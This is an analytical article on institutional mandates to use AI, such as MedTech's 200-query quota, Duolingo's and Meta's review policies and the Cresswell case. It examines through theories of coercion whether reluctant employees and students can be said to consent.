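# Required AI Use in Schools and Workplaces, and the Consent of Those Who Object

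## What an AI mandate is and what consent requires

An AI mandate is a rule or pressure from an institution that penalizes people for not using artificial intelligence. The penalty may be a fine, a lost promotion or an unmet degree requirement. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule at a large medical-device company in China under which an employee had to send 200 queries a month to the firm's AI assistant and could be fined RMB 200 for repeatedly falling short. Purdue University in Indiana instead requires undergraduates to show competence with AI before they can graduate. The employee and the student may both comply without complaining, but whether they have consented depends on what they knew and what would have happened if they had refused.

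Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) covers California's Senate Bill 947, a law on using AI to discipline or dismiss workers. Such laws concern what an employer may do to a worker with AI, which is a separate question from requiring workers to use it.

### Kinds of mandate

Mandates differ in strength. Encouragement falls just short of a mandate because there is no penalty for declining, though the people being encouraged may expect a mandate to follow. Osmonbekov (2026), in *As bosses push workers to use AI*, reports that the University of Kentucky had no AI directive when David Durman, an administrator there, began to notice "mounting suggestions" from colleagues and leadership about how to use the tools.

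Gong and colleagues observe that firms increasingly track AI use, even before they attach any consequences to it. An employee who knows that a manager can see a usage dashboard feels more pressure to use AI, even without a warning letter. The philosopher Scott Anderson (2012) argues more generally in *Coercion in Employment* that when staff know people lose their jobs for displeasing the boss, the boss only has to make a demand for them to infer the threat.

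Mandates at the next level make AI use part of performance reviews. Ross Kelly's ITPro article *If you thought RTO battles were bad* describes a 2025 memo in which Julia Liuson, who ran the Microsoft division responsible for the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, told staff that using AI was "no longer optional" and urged managers to consider it when judging performance. The article also cites a Financial Times report that the consultancy Accenture had told senior staff that "regular adoption" would count towards promotion. These mandates are hard to contest because AI use is one factor among several, and nobody can say how much it contributed to a disappointing rating. The strongest mandates carry outright penalties, such as a fine, dismissal or a withheld degree, which are harsher but also easier to see.

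Mandates also differ in what they demand. Some require people to use a tool, often by setting a usage target such as a number of queries per month or weekly active use. Others set a competency requirement, which is a demand for knowledge or skill that may not involve using a particular product. A student could in principle explain how a language model goes wrong without ever prompting one, if the assessor allows it. Others require people to attend training. California's 2026 legislation obliges public colleges to train students, faculty and staff on AI, according to *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026). The legal duty is on the colleges, so what an unwilling student must do depends on how they carry it out. Training seems the mildest demand because it takes some hours and leaves people free afterwards. Kelly, who dislikes AI mandates generally, concedes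 that some enforcement of training is justifiable, but notes that firms can require staff to take the course and then use the tool.

### How common AI use at work is

About half of American employees use AI at work. In May 2026, the polling company Gallup found that 52% used it at least a few times a year; Osmonbekov notes that the share was 21% in 2023. Gallup also found that 30% used it at least a few times a week that quarter, and 15% daily (Kemp, *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, 2026). By August the three figures were 53%, 32% and 16% (Gallup, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Daily use varied widely by industry, from 44% in technology and 29% in finance to between 8% and 17% in most others. A daily-use target therefore requires software workers to do what nearly half their industry already does, but in the low-use industries it requires something few workers do.

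The headline number counts even occasional users, such as someone who had a chatbot redraft one email in March and another in June. Pew Research Center's *About 1 in 5 U.S. workers now use AI in their job* (2025) asked instead how much of their work people do with AI. In September 2025, only 21% of workers said at least some of it, while 65% said not much or none. Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI* adds that AI usually assists with part of a task. Handing over the whole task is most common in designing software or computer systems, and even there only about 10% of workers described doing so.

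These surveys count how many people use AI, not how many are required to. The nearest thing to a measure of pressure comes from the American Psychological Association. In the National Academies' *Retraining Workers for the Age of AI*, the association's Dennis Stolle says that about one in five workers in its 2025 survey felt pressed by their employer to use AI, and about three in ten worried about falling behind if they did not. In the association's 2026 survey, which Osmonbekov cites, 37% worried about falling behind colleagues if they didn't use AI, and 48% feared that it could make some or all of their duties obsolete. Workers can feel pressed even where there is no rule, so the share under a real mandate could be well below one in five, or above it if people have stopped noticing the pressure. Kelly also cites a finding by CompTIA, a technology trade body, that roughly a third of companies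 require AI training, but CompTIA promotes such training and is a poor authority on how common it is.

*As AI use increases at work* (O'Brien and Sanders, 2026), an Associated Press report from April, found that many employees were choosing not to use AI, which suggests that many of them could still refuse without serious consequences.

### The three conditions of consent

Consent is agreement by someone who is able to decide, has adequate information, and has an acceptable way to say no. Philosophers worked out these conditions largely for medicine. Nir Eyal explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* that a doctor may not normally carry out a substantial intervention on a competent adult without consent that meets these conditions.

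Information is the condition that institutions can most easily meet. Eyal sets out three legal standards for how much to disclose: what professionals customarily mention, what a reasonable person would find pertinent, or what this particular person would find pertinent given her values. For a workplace AI tool, a reasonable person would presumably want to know whether the employer stores the text of queries, who reads it and whether it affects pay. The individual standard goes further, because somebody with a moral objection might care about facts that others would not. Eyal notes that ignorance of side effects does not invalidate consent when it results purely from the early state of the science. An employer unsure how five years of AI use will affect a skill can therefore still ask for agreement, provided that it admits the uncertainty. Many employers are far from this level of disclosure.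 In August 2026, only 26% of employees told Gallup that their organisation had communicated a clear plan for AI.

Capacity is the ability to make the particular decision in question, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* explains. Employees and undergraduates almost always have it. Young children may not, so a parent or guardian ordinarily has to decide for them.

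Voluntariness is the most difficult requirement of consent, partly because it comes in degrees. Eyal discusses three things that may undermine it: coercion, an inducement so alluring that it clouds judgement, and the lack of any decent alternative. In medicine, a decision needs more voluntariness and information when the intervention is riskier, has a greater impact, or is more controversial and value-laden, and when the person asking for consent has a conflict of interest. By the same reasoning, a decision to use software that summarises meetings needs very little of either, and a clinician's decision to use a tool that suggests diagnoses needs much more.

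A medical standard of consent may not suit an office. Eyal points out that in most commercial dealings the law does not require a seller to disclose everything relevant or to check that the buyer has understood, and that someone who has agreed to sell a car cannot change her mind, whereas a patient usually can. Employment falls in between, because a worker signs once and then takes instructions for years, many of which neither side foresaw. Her agreement to take the job is a decent reason to expect her to use a new spreadsheet program, but a weaker reason to expect her to use a tool that takes over part of the thinking her employer hired her to do.

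### Consent and acquiescence

Acquiescence is going along with a requirement because the consequences of refusing are too severe. From outside, it looks the same as consent. A usage log records the same query whether the person who typed it was keen, indifferent or privately appalled. High usage therefore doesn't prove that a firm's staff have accepted AI.

Silence is no better as evidence of consent. In medical ethics, defenders of "presumed consent" argue that failing to object can stand in for agreement as long as opting out is easy. Critics call this a fiction and say that silence means yes only where a shared convention gives it that meaning, as when a patient holds out an arm for the needle. On either view, an employer cannot infer consent from silence unless anyone may opt out without giving a legally protected reason.

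Some earlier philosophers thought the distinction mattered less. Anderson's *Coercion*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows that Thomas Hobbes held that agreements made out of fear are valid, and that Thomas Aquinas did not think fear of violence made an act involuntary. John Stuart Mill paid more attention to milder pressures, and observed that social intolerance leads people to disguise their opinions but does not eliminate them. In an office where everyone seems enthusiastic about AI, some people may be hiding their objections.

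### When pressure defeats consent

Suppose that an employer tells a worker to use AI or lose a promotion, and she complies. Did she consent? One family of theories answers by asking whether the employer made a threat. It begins with a 1969 essay by the American philosopher Robert Nozick. On Anderson's simplified version of Nozick's account, the employer coerces her if and only if:

1. it aims to keep her from refusing;
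2. it communicates a claim to her;
3. the claim is that, if she refuses, it will bring about some consequence that makes refusing less attractive than complying;
4. she finds the claim credible;
5. she does not refuse;
6. part of her reason is to make that consequence less likely.

The fifth condition has the odd result that a worker who refuses to comply and loses the promotion has not been coerced, because the attempt failed. Some later writers instead treat coercion as something the coercer does, whether or not it works.

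All six conditions can hold in the promotion case, but very similar conditions hold when a travel agent refuses to provide a holiday until the customer pays. A threat, unlike an offer, leaves its recipient worse off than she would otherwise have been. Nozick took the baseline for this comparison to be the "normal or natural or expected course of events", which could mean either what usually happens or what ought to happen. In his example, a slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip one beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with the slave's usual day, but a threat compared with how anyone should treat a human being. Nozick resolved the ambiguity by using whichever baseline the recipient prefers. Anderson shows that if preferences settled every case, an employer who threatens to fire shirkers would be coercing them, because workers would like to be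 paid for doing nothing.

Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book *Coercion* became the standard treatment, used the moral baseline. He asked whether a proposal threatens to make a person worse off than she ought to be, typically by violating a right, and whether it leaves her no reasonable choice but to give in.

The worker's case depends on facts that the description leaves out. If the firm has always promoted people on results, and she has the results, then she could expect a promotion, and the AI condition takes it away. If promotion was only ever a possibility, the employer is making an offer. On Wertheimer's test, her expectations matter less than her entitlements. An employer that is free to set the criteria for promotion, and picks one that bears on the work, does her no wrong, unless a contract fixes other criteria. Kiener's *Coercion* says a proposal can also be illegitimate because it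 ties a lawful act to a demand that should not be attached to it, as blackmail does. Even so, she can pass up the promotion and keep her job, so it is hard to argue that she had no reasonable choice, and her case is probably not coercion on Wertheimer's test.

In the other family of theories, whether she is coerced depends on what she is left with if she refuses. For Joel Feinberg, a proposal coerces when it rearranges a person's options so that she must comply or suffer an unacceptable consequence, and how bad the consequence is depends on how she regards it. Serena Olsaretti judges acceptability by an objective list of needs. If the worker's present salary covers her needs, she is not coerced on Olsaretti's version, but she might be on Feinberg's if she has spent ten years working towards this post. The two versions agree if the firm dismisses people who fail to advance, because losing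 the promotion then means losing the job.

This approach has a well-known difficulty. A rich patient whose only alternative to an unpleasant drug is death has no acceptable alternative either, yet Eyal observes that nobody thinks her consent to the drug is void. One reply is that a lack of alternatives undermines consent only when the party making the proposal has unfairly removed them. That reply does not help employers, because they are the ones who penalize refusal.

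For AI mandates, the question about alternatives is the more useful of the two, because baselines change. The first firm to make promotion depend on AI use takes away something its staff expected. Once every firm in the industry does the same, nobody expects otherwise, so the requirement no longer counts as a threat on the statistical baseline, even though refusing has become harder. Anderson's short encyclopedia entry *Coercive Wage Offers* describes a related argument by G. A. Cohen that workers may each be free to escape a condition while being collectively unfree, because there are not enough ways out for all of them. A programmer who dislikes AI can look for a firm that does not require it, but if all such programmers did so at once, there might not be enough of those firms.

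Anderson's own theory cuts across both families and suits employment well. An employer coerces when it uses a large advantage in power to impose demands that it chooses at will. Demands that the business must make to serve its customers are not coercive, because competition imposes them on the employer too. The employer's power depends on the worker's other options, and Anderson's 2012 example of someone with little to fear was a programmer with several job offers. So the worker's case depends on why the firm wants her to use AI. If the tool makes the work better, the demand is part of the job. Kelly suspects that many firms instead want to show the board that people are using the software it paid for, and a demand made for that reason looks much more arbitrary. Anderson admits that the line has large grey areas, and a mandate whose benefits nobody has measured falls within them.

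Kiener distinguishes pressure that wrongs someone, pressure that voids her consent and pressure that reduces her blame for what she then does. The same threat may be enough for one and not for another, so a finding of "no coercion" on one question doesn't settle the others. The worker who wanted her promotion may have no grounds to say her consent was invalid, but she may still have a fair complaint if the tool makes a mistake and her manager holds her responsible.

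### What a reluctant user may object to

Some reluctance is habit or self-interest. Gong and colleagues mention attachment to established routines, the effort of learning, and the fear that showing what AI can do will put one's own job at risk. Other objections would remain if the tool were easy and the job secure. A concession that satisfies one objector may be worthless to another, so it matters which of these somebody holds:

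- Handing over judgement. Durman, who has been a Humanist for 30 years, told Osmonbekov that offloading any decision-making, or any interpreting of the world, reduces a person's ability to act towards the goals of that faith. Improving the tool does not help, and may make matters worse, since people lean harder on something that is usually right.
- Loss of skill. Deskilling is the loss of an ability that a person already had, which differs from never acquiring it, the greater risk for a student. The test in both cases is unassisted performance, how well someone does the task once the AI is gone. This objection makes a prediction, so evidence can defeat it.
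- Data collection. The medical-device company's platform kept the full text and time of every query, and the researchers could link those logs to personnel records and sales figures. A log of questions is also a log of what somebody did not know. A tool that stores nothing would meet the objection completely.
- Harm to other people and the environment: the electricity and water that data centres consume, or the treatment of the workers who label training data. The objector does not want to contribute, and only non-use will do. A competency requirement that she can satisfy by reading and writing about AI might not trouble her at all.
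- Answering for errors. The person who signs the brief or the prescription carries the blame for what the tool got wrong. She may be quite willing to use it, if she can overrule it and has the time to check its work, or if the institution that required it agrees to share the blame.

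## A company that required 200 AI queries a month

The company with the 200-query rule makes cardiovascular devices and employs about 9,000 people in 46 local branches. The researchers call it MedTech Corp to protect its confidentiality. On March 1, 2025, it opened an internal AI assistant to everyone who did not work on the production line, including salespeople, engineers, technical support staff and administrators. The assistant ran on language models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which MedTech had adapted to its technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. Gong and colleagues describe one plausible use, in which a salesperson preparing for a hospital visit could put together a profile of the account and a tailored pitch in about 10 minutes instead of 40 to 60.

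By the end of March, only 14.8% of employees had sent the AI tool even one query. On March 31, the chief executive's office ordered all non-production staff, about 5,000 people, to send at least 200 queries a month. *The Double-Edged Sword of Mandatory AI Adoption* (Gong, Li and Pu, 2026), a teaching case on the same firm, adds that the company allowed a 10% margin, so only people who sent fewer than 180 queries received a formal warning. Repeated shortfalls led to a fine of RMB 200, about 2% of average monthly pay, or 7% of performance-based pay.

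Two hundred queries come to about ten per working day, or a little over three hours a month at a minute each. Neither account mentions an opt-out. An employee could refuse to use the assistant only by accepting the warning and then the fine. Most people could probably afford the fine, but a formal warning may have worried them more.

### How employees met the target

The share of employees who had ever used the assistant rose to 46% by the end of April and 59.1% by the end of June. About two in five had therefore never used it, even after three months of being required to. Gong and colleagues give no count of warnings or fines, so these employees may have paid the fines, or their branches may not have enforced the rule. Use was patchy later as well. Staff sent at least one query in only 54% of the monthly records from March to December, with one record per employee per month.

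The company imposed the order on every branch at once, leaving no comparison group to show how many people would have tried the assistant by June anyway. The order very likely had some effect, since 31.2% of staff first used the tool in April alone, but the size of that effect is unknown.

Many of the employees who used the assistant were plainly aiming for 200 queries a month. In months when an employee was active, 12% of the totals were exactly 200 and 95% were no higher than 220. People who used the assistant only when they needed it would not have reached exactly 200 so often. Employees also put off many of their queries until the end of the month, when each of the last few days accounted for 7% or 8% of the month's queries, compared with about 3% for each working day in the first half.

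The text of the queries is the most direct evidence of gaming, which is use that meets a target without serving the work. Under the 200-query target, 31% of queries either repeated a query the same employee had already made that month or were unrelated to work. One person asked for a speech for a groom to give when he collects his bride, another asked whether air-frying deep-sea fish destroys the omega-3, and another asked for a logic puzzle for a fourth-grader.

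The sorting of queries behind the 31% seems sound. The researchers used a language model to classify each query as related to work or not, without giving it the date or the target in force. Three people independently labelled 1,000 of the same queries. The model's agreement with their majority label scored 0.815, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The true amount of padding could be lower or higher than 31%. Some of the queries counted may have been sincere, since people may repeat a question because the first answer was poor, or ask an off-task one out of curiosity. The count may also have missed some padding. The researchers counted a query as repeated only if it exactly matched an earlier one, so a query with one word changed didn't qualify. A question about work could also be filler. In one query they list, an employee asked whether it is correct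 that medical devices must basically be safe and effective, which someone at a medical-device company presumably knew. Still, the rush at the end of the month makes it hard to believe that most of the 31% was innocent.

Evidence this detailed is rare. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) note in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* that reports of employees inflating their AI use elsewhere "remain anecdotal", even though some technology firms have had leaderboards or spending minimums for tokens, the units of text by which AI providers bill. In a survey by the hiring company Howdy.com, covered by HR Dive, one in six of more than 1,000 full-time American workers admitted that they sometimes pretend to use AI. This differs from MedTech, where employees had to type something because the company checked the logs.

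### Why rewarding a count distorts it

Management scholars described this problem long before AI. Kerr (1995), in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, an update of a 1975 article, observed that people find out what an organisation rewards and then "seek to do (or at least pretend to do)" those things, often neglecting everything else. He described an insurance company that gave nearly all its staff similar raises whatever the quality of their work, but withheld the whole raise from anyone who was absent or late three times in six months. The scheme therefore encouraged attendance, although the company wanted good performance. Because it counted absences rather than days, a worker close to the limit could extend the second absence until the earlier one no longer counted. Kerr blamed such schemes partly on managers' fascination with "objective" criteria, simple numbers that work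 in highly predictable jobs but cause trouble in most others.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave the idea a mathematical form. In their model, an employer pays a worker a fixed sum plus a rate for whatever it can measure. The worker divides her effort among several tasks, weighing her pay against the burden of the work. When the tasks compete for her attention, a higher rate on one draws effort away from the others. A factory that pays by the piece may get more pieces of worse quality, and a school that pays teachers by test scores may get less curiosity and creative thinking. The harder the neglected tasks are to measure, therefore, the weaker the reward for the measured one should be. In some cases, the best contract is a fixed wage with no incentive, even when the employer has a good measure of output and workers respond strongly to incentives.

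An AI assistant fits this description well, because a company can easily count queries but can hardly measure whether an answer helped. Suppose a salesperson has 60 real questions for the assistant in a typical month. Under a target of 200, she has to find another 140, and whatever she thinks of AI, inventing them is quicker than finding 140 more problems that the assistant could solve.

Unlike an employer that pays a piece rate, MedTech punished people for falling below a threshold and paid them nothing for the 201st query, which explains why so few went past 220. A small bonus for each query would probably have removed the cluster at 200 but left the padding or made it worse.

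In *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, Boettger and Greer (1994) replied to Kerr that organisations often need to serve two contradictory goals at once, and so may have good reason for a reward that looks inconsistent. MedTech wanted staff to try the assistant and also to use it well. Counting queries is a reasonable way to get people to try it, and if most of them needed a push to discover that it was useful, some padding might be acceptable. This argument supports a temporary quota better than a permanent one, because staff who have already tried the assistant no longer need a push to try it.

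### Halving the target

In July 2025, after branches reported that staff found 200 queries time-consuming and hard to complete, headquarters lowered the target to 100. It announced the change in a memo instead of a formal notice, and some branches took 100 as the new rule while others took it as a guideline and waited for confirmation. Excluding four very small branches, 19 switched to 100 in July, eight more switched between August and December, and 15 were still enforcing 200 at the end of the year.

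Those 15 branches did not announce the change, and the assistant's screen showed employees their running total but not the target. Local managers could therefore keep penalizing people for missing a target that headquarters had already judged too demanding. Employees who complied in those branches in November may not have known about the change, which would have mattered to almost anyone deciding whether to object.

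The muddle allowed Gong and colleagues to measure the effect of the lower target. If a branch switches in July and its staff then send fewer queries, the lower target may be the cause, but staff may also have been on holiday or tired of the novelty. A difference-in-differences design accounts for this by subtracting the change over the same period in a branch that did not switch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that average use falls from 110 queries to 75 in the branch that switched and from 100 to 94 in the one that did not. Six of the 35 lost queries would probably have gone anyway, so the estimated effect of the lower target is a fall of 29.

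The design is "staggered" because branches switched in different months. A branch that switched in September can serve as a comparison in July and August, and the 15 that never switched can serve as one throughout. With about 44,000 monthly records of individual employees, the researchers estimated an equation that amounts to this:

*queries = the employee's usual level + that month's company-wide change + β × (1 if her branch has switched, 0 if not) + chance*

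The usual level accounts for lasting differences between people, such as the kind of job they do, and the company-wide change accounts for anything that affected everyone, such as a public holiday. β is the effect of the lower target after accounting for both.

These findings assume that, without the switch, the branches that switched would have followed the same course as the others. Nobody can check this directly, but the indirect evidence is good. Use moved in parallel in both groups before the switch, and neither a branch's size nor its earlier AI use predicted when it would switch. Branches that eventually switched started with 88 queries a month per employee, compared with 67 at the others, but chance could produce such a gap among 42 branches, and a different starting level does not by itself bias the estimate. When the researchers randomly shuffled the switching dates among branches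 1,000 times, the resulting effects centred on zero, far from the real estimate.

Lowering the target reduced use by 28.69 queries per employee per month, or about 30% of the average. Repeated or off-task queries fell by 25.97, or about two thirds, and made up about 90% of the reduction. Work-related queries that weren't repeated fell by 2.72, or about 7%, a change too small to distinguish from none. Total use fell by much less than 100 queries per employee because many employees had never been near 200.

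The averages conceal large differences between groups of employees, which can be worked out from the estimates by Gong and colleagues:

| Employees | Change in all monthly queries | Repeated or off-task | Work-related and not repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −28.7 | −26.0 | −2.7 |
| Sent 180 to 220 in at least one month under the old target | −59.3 | −39.3 | −20.0 |
| Never in that range | +1.4 | −12.9 | +14.3 |
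| Used the assistant before the order | −53.3 | −38.0 | −15.3 |
| Had not used it before the order | −23.3 | −23.5 | +0.2 |

People who had tried the assistant voluntarily in March cut their use by more than twice as much as those who had not. Most of the queries they dropped were repeated or off-task, so they had been padding their counts too. Managers also cut their use by 44 queries a month, compared with 26 for other staff.

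The early users also dropped 15 work-related queries a month, which are harder to interpret. They may have been padding that happened to mention medical devices. Or the higher target may have pushed interested people into extra uses that had some value, which halving the target would have lost. The overall estimate doesn't rule out such a loss, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 14 fewer work-related queries a month to seven more. When the researchers allowed each branch its own trend over time, the estimated loss rose to 8.68 queries a month and padding's share of the decline fell to 73%. However, the most specific queries, such as those about a particular product for a particular customer, increased by 11.5 a month.

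Padding continued under the lower target. Repeated or off-task queries still made up 18% of the total, and 11% of active users now sent exactly 100.

### The rise in sales

When the target fell, monthly sales rose by 7% among the company's sales staff, more than 500 people in eight branches. They were the only employees whose individual output the researchers could observe. The confidence interval runs from about 1% to 14%, so the lower target probably helped, but the benefit could have been slight. Leaving out any one branch gives a similar figure, so no single branch accounts for the result.

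Gong and colleagues suggest that salespeople wasted less time on the quota, asked the assistant better questions, or no longer had to catch up on queries at the end of the month when they should have been selling. They cannot separate these explanations, and the amounts don't quite match. Sales staff sent about 30 fewer queries a month. Even at five minutes each, a high estimate for a pasted question, that saves two and a half hours, less than 2% of a working month.

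The researchers' other sales figures are consistent with this. Salespeople tended to sell less in months when they sent more repeated or off-task queries, and more in months when they sent more work-related ones. But those correlations are small. By the researchers' estimates, 28 fewer padded queries would go with sales about 0.7% higher, a tenth of the 7% rise they found. The end-of-month rush could account for more of the rise if that is when salespeople close their deals. Otherwise, some of it is probably luck. Causation may also run the other way, because a salesperson with several live deals has more to ask about and more to sell.

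Gong, Li and Pu made a stronger claim in January, when they wrote that high total use went with lower sales. In the September paper, the link between total queries and sales is too weak to distinguish from chance, and a pattern appears only after the researchers separate padding from work. The count was therefore close to useless as a guide to performance for a manager who saw only the totals.

Agarwal and colleagues found something similar among 404 software engineers at JetBrains, a maker of programming tools. When an engineer's token use doubled from one week to another, the number of code changes they submitted rose by only about 10%. Among weeks with similar numbers of changes, heavy users consumed at least 39 times as many tokens as light ones. Some of that extra use was not necessarily waste, since it may have gone into planning or analysis that never becomes code. Agarwal and colleagues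 conclude that companies should use token counts at most to manage costs, and should judge work by its results.

Gong and colleagues had no individual results for MedTech's engineers, support staff and administrators. They also do not know whether employees acted on the assistant's answers, so the study cannot show whether the requirement led to more mistakes, though it could have. For example, one employee asked whether the mechanical safety of a powered medical device falls under the electrical-safety rules, and a wrong answer might end up in a regulatory file. Neither account of the company discusses who would be responsible for such an error.

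### What the counts show about consent

Two employees could both have finished May with a count of 200, and their manager would have seen no difference between them. One might have liked the assistant, had 60 real questions for it and made up the rest, while the other objected to it and pasted in the same question over and over. Reading the queries would have distinguished them, but it would not have been a reliable test of willingness. People who had chosen the tool freely also padded their counts, and a reluctant but conscientious employee might have filled her quota with sensible questions about work. Those who never used the assistant were not necessarily objectors, since some may have had no use for it and decided to risk the fine.

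Researchers met the same difficulty with earlier workplace software. In *Do I really have to?*, Brown, Massey and colleagues noted that most studies of technology adoption looked at voluntary use. They expected the usual factors, usefulness and ease of use, to affect adoption differently under a mandate. *User adoption of mandatory enterprise technology* found that stockbrokers in Africa became more negative about a required system over time. Because they had to keep using it, usage data could easily have failed to show the change.

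Gong and colleagues did not measure how employees felt about the assistant, and no branch dropped the mandate, so the study does not show who would have kept using the assistant without it. The best evidence of willingness in the logs is voluntary use. In March, when there was no penalty, 14.8% of staff used the assistant. In later months, the voluntary use was whatever people sent beyond the target. Under the 200-query rule, only 5% of active users' monthly counts went above 220. Under the 100-query rule, 25% went above 110, though some of those counts came from people still aiming for 200. So there was some real demand for the assistant, but much less than the total counts implied.

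Padding may also have given some objectors a way to refuse in private. A person who did not want to hand her judgement to a machine could meet the quota with recipes and puzzles and keep the assistant away from her actual work. This took a few hours a month and required some dishonesty. It did not help someone who objected to the electricity that AI consumes, because junk queries consume electricity too. It could make things worse for someone worried about data collection, because people who ran out of work questions put personal ones into the company's logs. One employee wrote to the assistant about missing lost friendships and regretting past mistakes.

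Headquarters cut the target because employees had told their branches that 200 queries a month was too many. It had every query on file but did not review the queries or the usage figures first.

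## Duolingo's reversal and the employer's right to require AI

Duolingo, the American language-learning app company, went further than MedTech and stopped judging employees on their AI use at all, about a year after it started. On April 28, 2025, the chief executive, Luis von Ahn, told staff in a memo that the company would be "AI-first". Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, reproduced the main points. AI use would count in hiring and performance reviews, teams would get new staff only if they could not automate more of their work, and the company would gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could do. Von Ahn did not require a set number of queries, so employees could not tell how much use was enough.

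He also posted the memo on LinkedIn, where angry long-time users commented that they were deleting the app. Von Ahn later admitted that he "did not expect the blowback" (Munis, 2026, *‘I’m not going to force you’*). In a second memo in May, which Willison (2025) also quoted, he wrote that he did not see AI replacing Duolingo's employees and that the company was hiring as fast as before. In August he said that the first memo had lacked context and that Duolingo had never laid off full-time staff (Coacci, 2025, *Duolingo CEO admits his controversial AI memo ‘did not give enough context’*). Both statements addressed fears about jobs, but neither changed the review criterion.

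Some employees had a different complaint, asking whether the company just wanted them to use AI for its own sake. In April 2026, von Ahn said on a podcast that Duolingo had backtracked. He said it had felt as though the company was pushing something that "in some cases did not fit" instead of holding people accountable for results. AI could often help people do their jobs, he said, but if it couldn't, "I'm not going to force you to do that". Poor fit is a common reason for avoiding AI. Munis cites a survey by WalkMe, which sells software that helps companies get staff to use digital tools, in which more than a third of employees had skipped AI on some tasks because it would interrupt their work or take longer.

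The new policy protects an employee who declines to use AI for a task it does badly. The policy does less for someone who objects to AI even when it works, because the company will still judge her results alongside those of colleagues who use it. Munis reports a change only to reviews, so the conditions on hiring and headcount may still apply. Duolingo also kept promoting AI. *Teaching Engineers, Trusting AI* (Deitke, 2026) describes the company's workshops and dashboards for engineers, and an AI code-review system that cut the time to merge a change from 18 hours to 12.

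On the same podcast, in April 2026, von Ahn said that AI was not yet better than humans at coding. That claim is now out of date, at least for well-defined tasks. In November, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that the models usually matched or beat the skilled people it had tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. Running a whole company's engineering is harder. *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan* (Shanklin, 2026) reported in August that Meta had dropped a plan to lay off thousands of people because the AI wasn't good enough. In any case, von Ahn's reason for dropping the metric does not depend on AI being worse than people. As the tools improve, avoiding them will hurt an employee's results more, so a company that judges results will have less need to count her use.

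### Where other firms stand

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has also dropped its rule. In November 2025, its head of people, Janelle Gale, told staff that using AI to get results was now a "core expectation" and that their reviews would assess how they did so, according to HR Grapevine (2025). Fortune (2026) reports that in January Meta began offering its highest performers bonuses of more than 200%. One employee built a leaderboard of the 250 people who used the most tokens, and some staff left AI agents running for hours to raise their totals. The employee took the leaderboard down in April after its data leaked. Meta said it had not asked for this.

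Meta changed its policy in September 2026, telling engineers that it would not use token counts or dashboards of AI adoption to evaluate their impact. Its new review guidance allowed people to achieve results with "AI or other means". *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a June memo to about 6,000 employees had warned that the company's internal AI costs would run into billions of dollars, after staff used 73.7 trillion tokens in little more than 30 days. Gizmodo adds that Google was reportedly limiting Meta's supply of tokens that month. Meta therefore had strong financial reasons to stop rewarding heavy use, whether or not anyone objected to AI.

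Meta calls the September change a clarification and says it always judged people on their contributions. Some employees told WIRED that the change was small but welcome, because they no longer felt pressure to use AI where it didn't help. They still expect managers to want evidence that they can use it. Meta is also encouraging staff to try Hatch, an internal agent that operates a browser and other applications, though it says this is voluntary. The company has moved from a mandate back to encouragement, and token use is still rising.

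A measure of AI use can also hurt employees who never refused to use AI, if it doesn't distinguish refusal from absence. In July, 26 Meta employees sued over the company's May layoffs, alleging that it had used token dashboards, among other data, to choose whom to dismiss. All 26 had taken protected leave, and they argue that nobody can build up such scores while on medical or family leave. Meta told the Associated Press that people, not AI, made the decisions and that the claims lack merit (Ortutay and Olson, 2026, *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers*).

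Other firms have tied AI to reviews, pay or promotion. Shopify, which makes software for online shops, announced its rule a few weeks before Duolingo did. ITPro covers Accenture's promotion rule, and Munis covers raises at Omnisend, a marketing-software company. *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them* (Stoller, 2026) describes the most recent case, the cybersecurity company Mimecast.

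| Firm | What counts | What a non-user may lose | Date of account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopify | AI use, through questions in performance and peer reviews | A good review | April 2025 |
| Accenture | "Regular adoption" by senior staff | Promotion | Early 2026 |
| Omnisend | Time and money saved, results, and how widely colleagues adopt the employee's AI workflows | A raise of 2% to 4% | April 2026 |
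| Mimecast | AI's place in the employee's work, but not time saved | A rating of "meeting expectations" | December 2026 |

Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, told staff that he did not think it feasible to opt out of learning to use AI, though they were welcome to try. Omnisend's policy appears the mildest, because an employee who ignores AI keeps her present salary. By the usual test, the raise for using AI is therefore an offer, not a threat. But if the money comes out of the budget for ordinary raises, she loses part of her own raise to fund her colleagues' rewards.

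Mimecast's policy is harder to classify. Tim Seamans, its vice president of AI acceleration, says the company does not reward people for how much they use AI, and he advises other firms against prescribing how staff use it. Yet AI agents send managers regular reports on each employee's use. Bonuses depend partly on company targets that do not formally require AI, though Seamans calls them "almost unachievable" without it. He also says that employees who do not adopt an "AI-native mindset" would tend to be rated below expectations. Mimecast might therefore tell an objector only that she has under-delivered, which is much harder to dispute than a claim that she broke a rule about AI.

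### The employer's argument from the contract

An employer could defend any of these policies by saying that its workers consented when they took the job. The argument has four premises:

1. The employment contract lets the employer decide which tools its staff use.
2. The worker agreed to the contract.
3. She may leave if she dislikes the tools.
4. AI is a tool like any other.

If all four are true, the employer may conclude that she has already agreed to use AI and does not need to be asked again.

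Courts have accepted something close to the first premise. In *Cresswell v Board of Inland Revenue* (1984), British tax officers objected to working with a new computer system. The High Court in England held that employees must adapt to new methods if their employer provides the necessary training. The judge reasoned that the officers would be doing the same jobs in a different way. The Revenue could withhold pay from those who refused.

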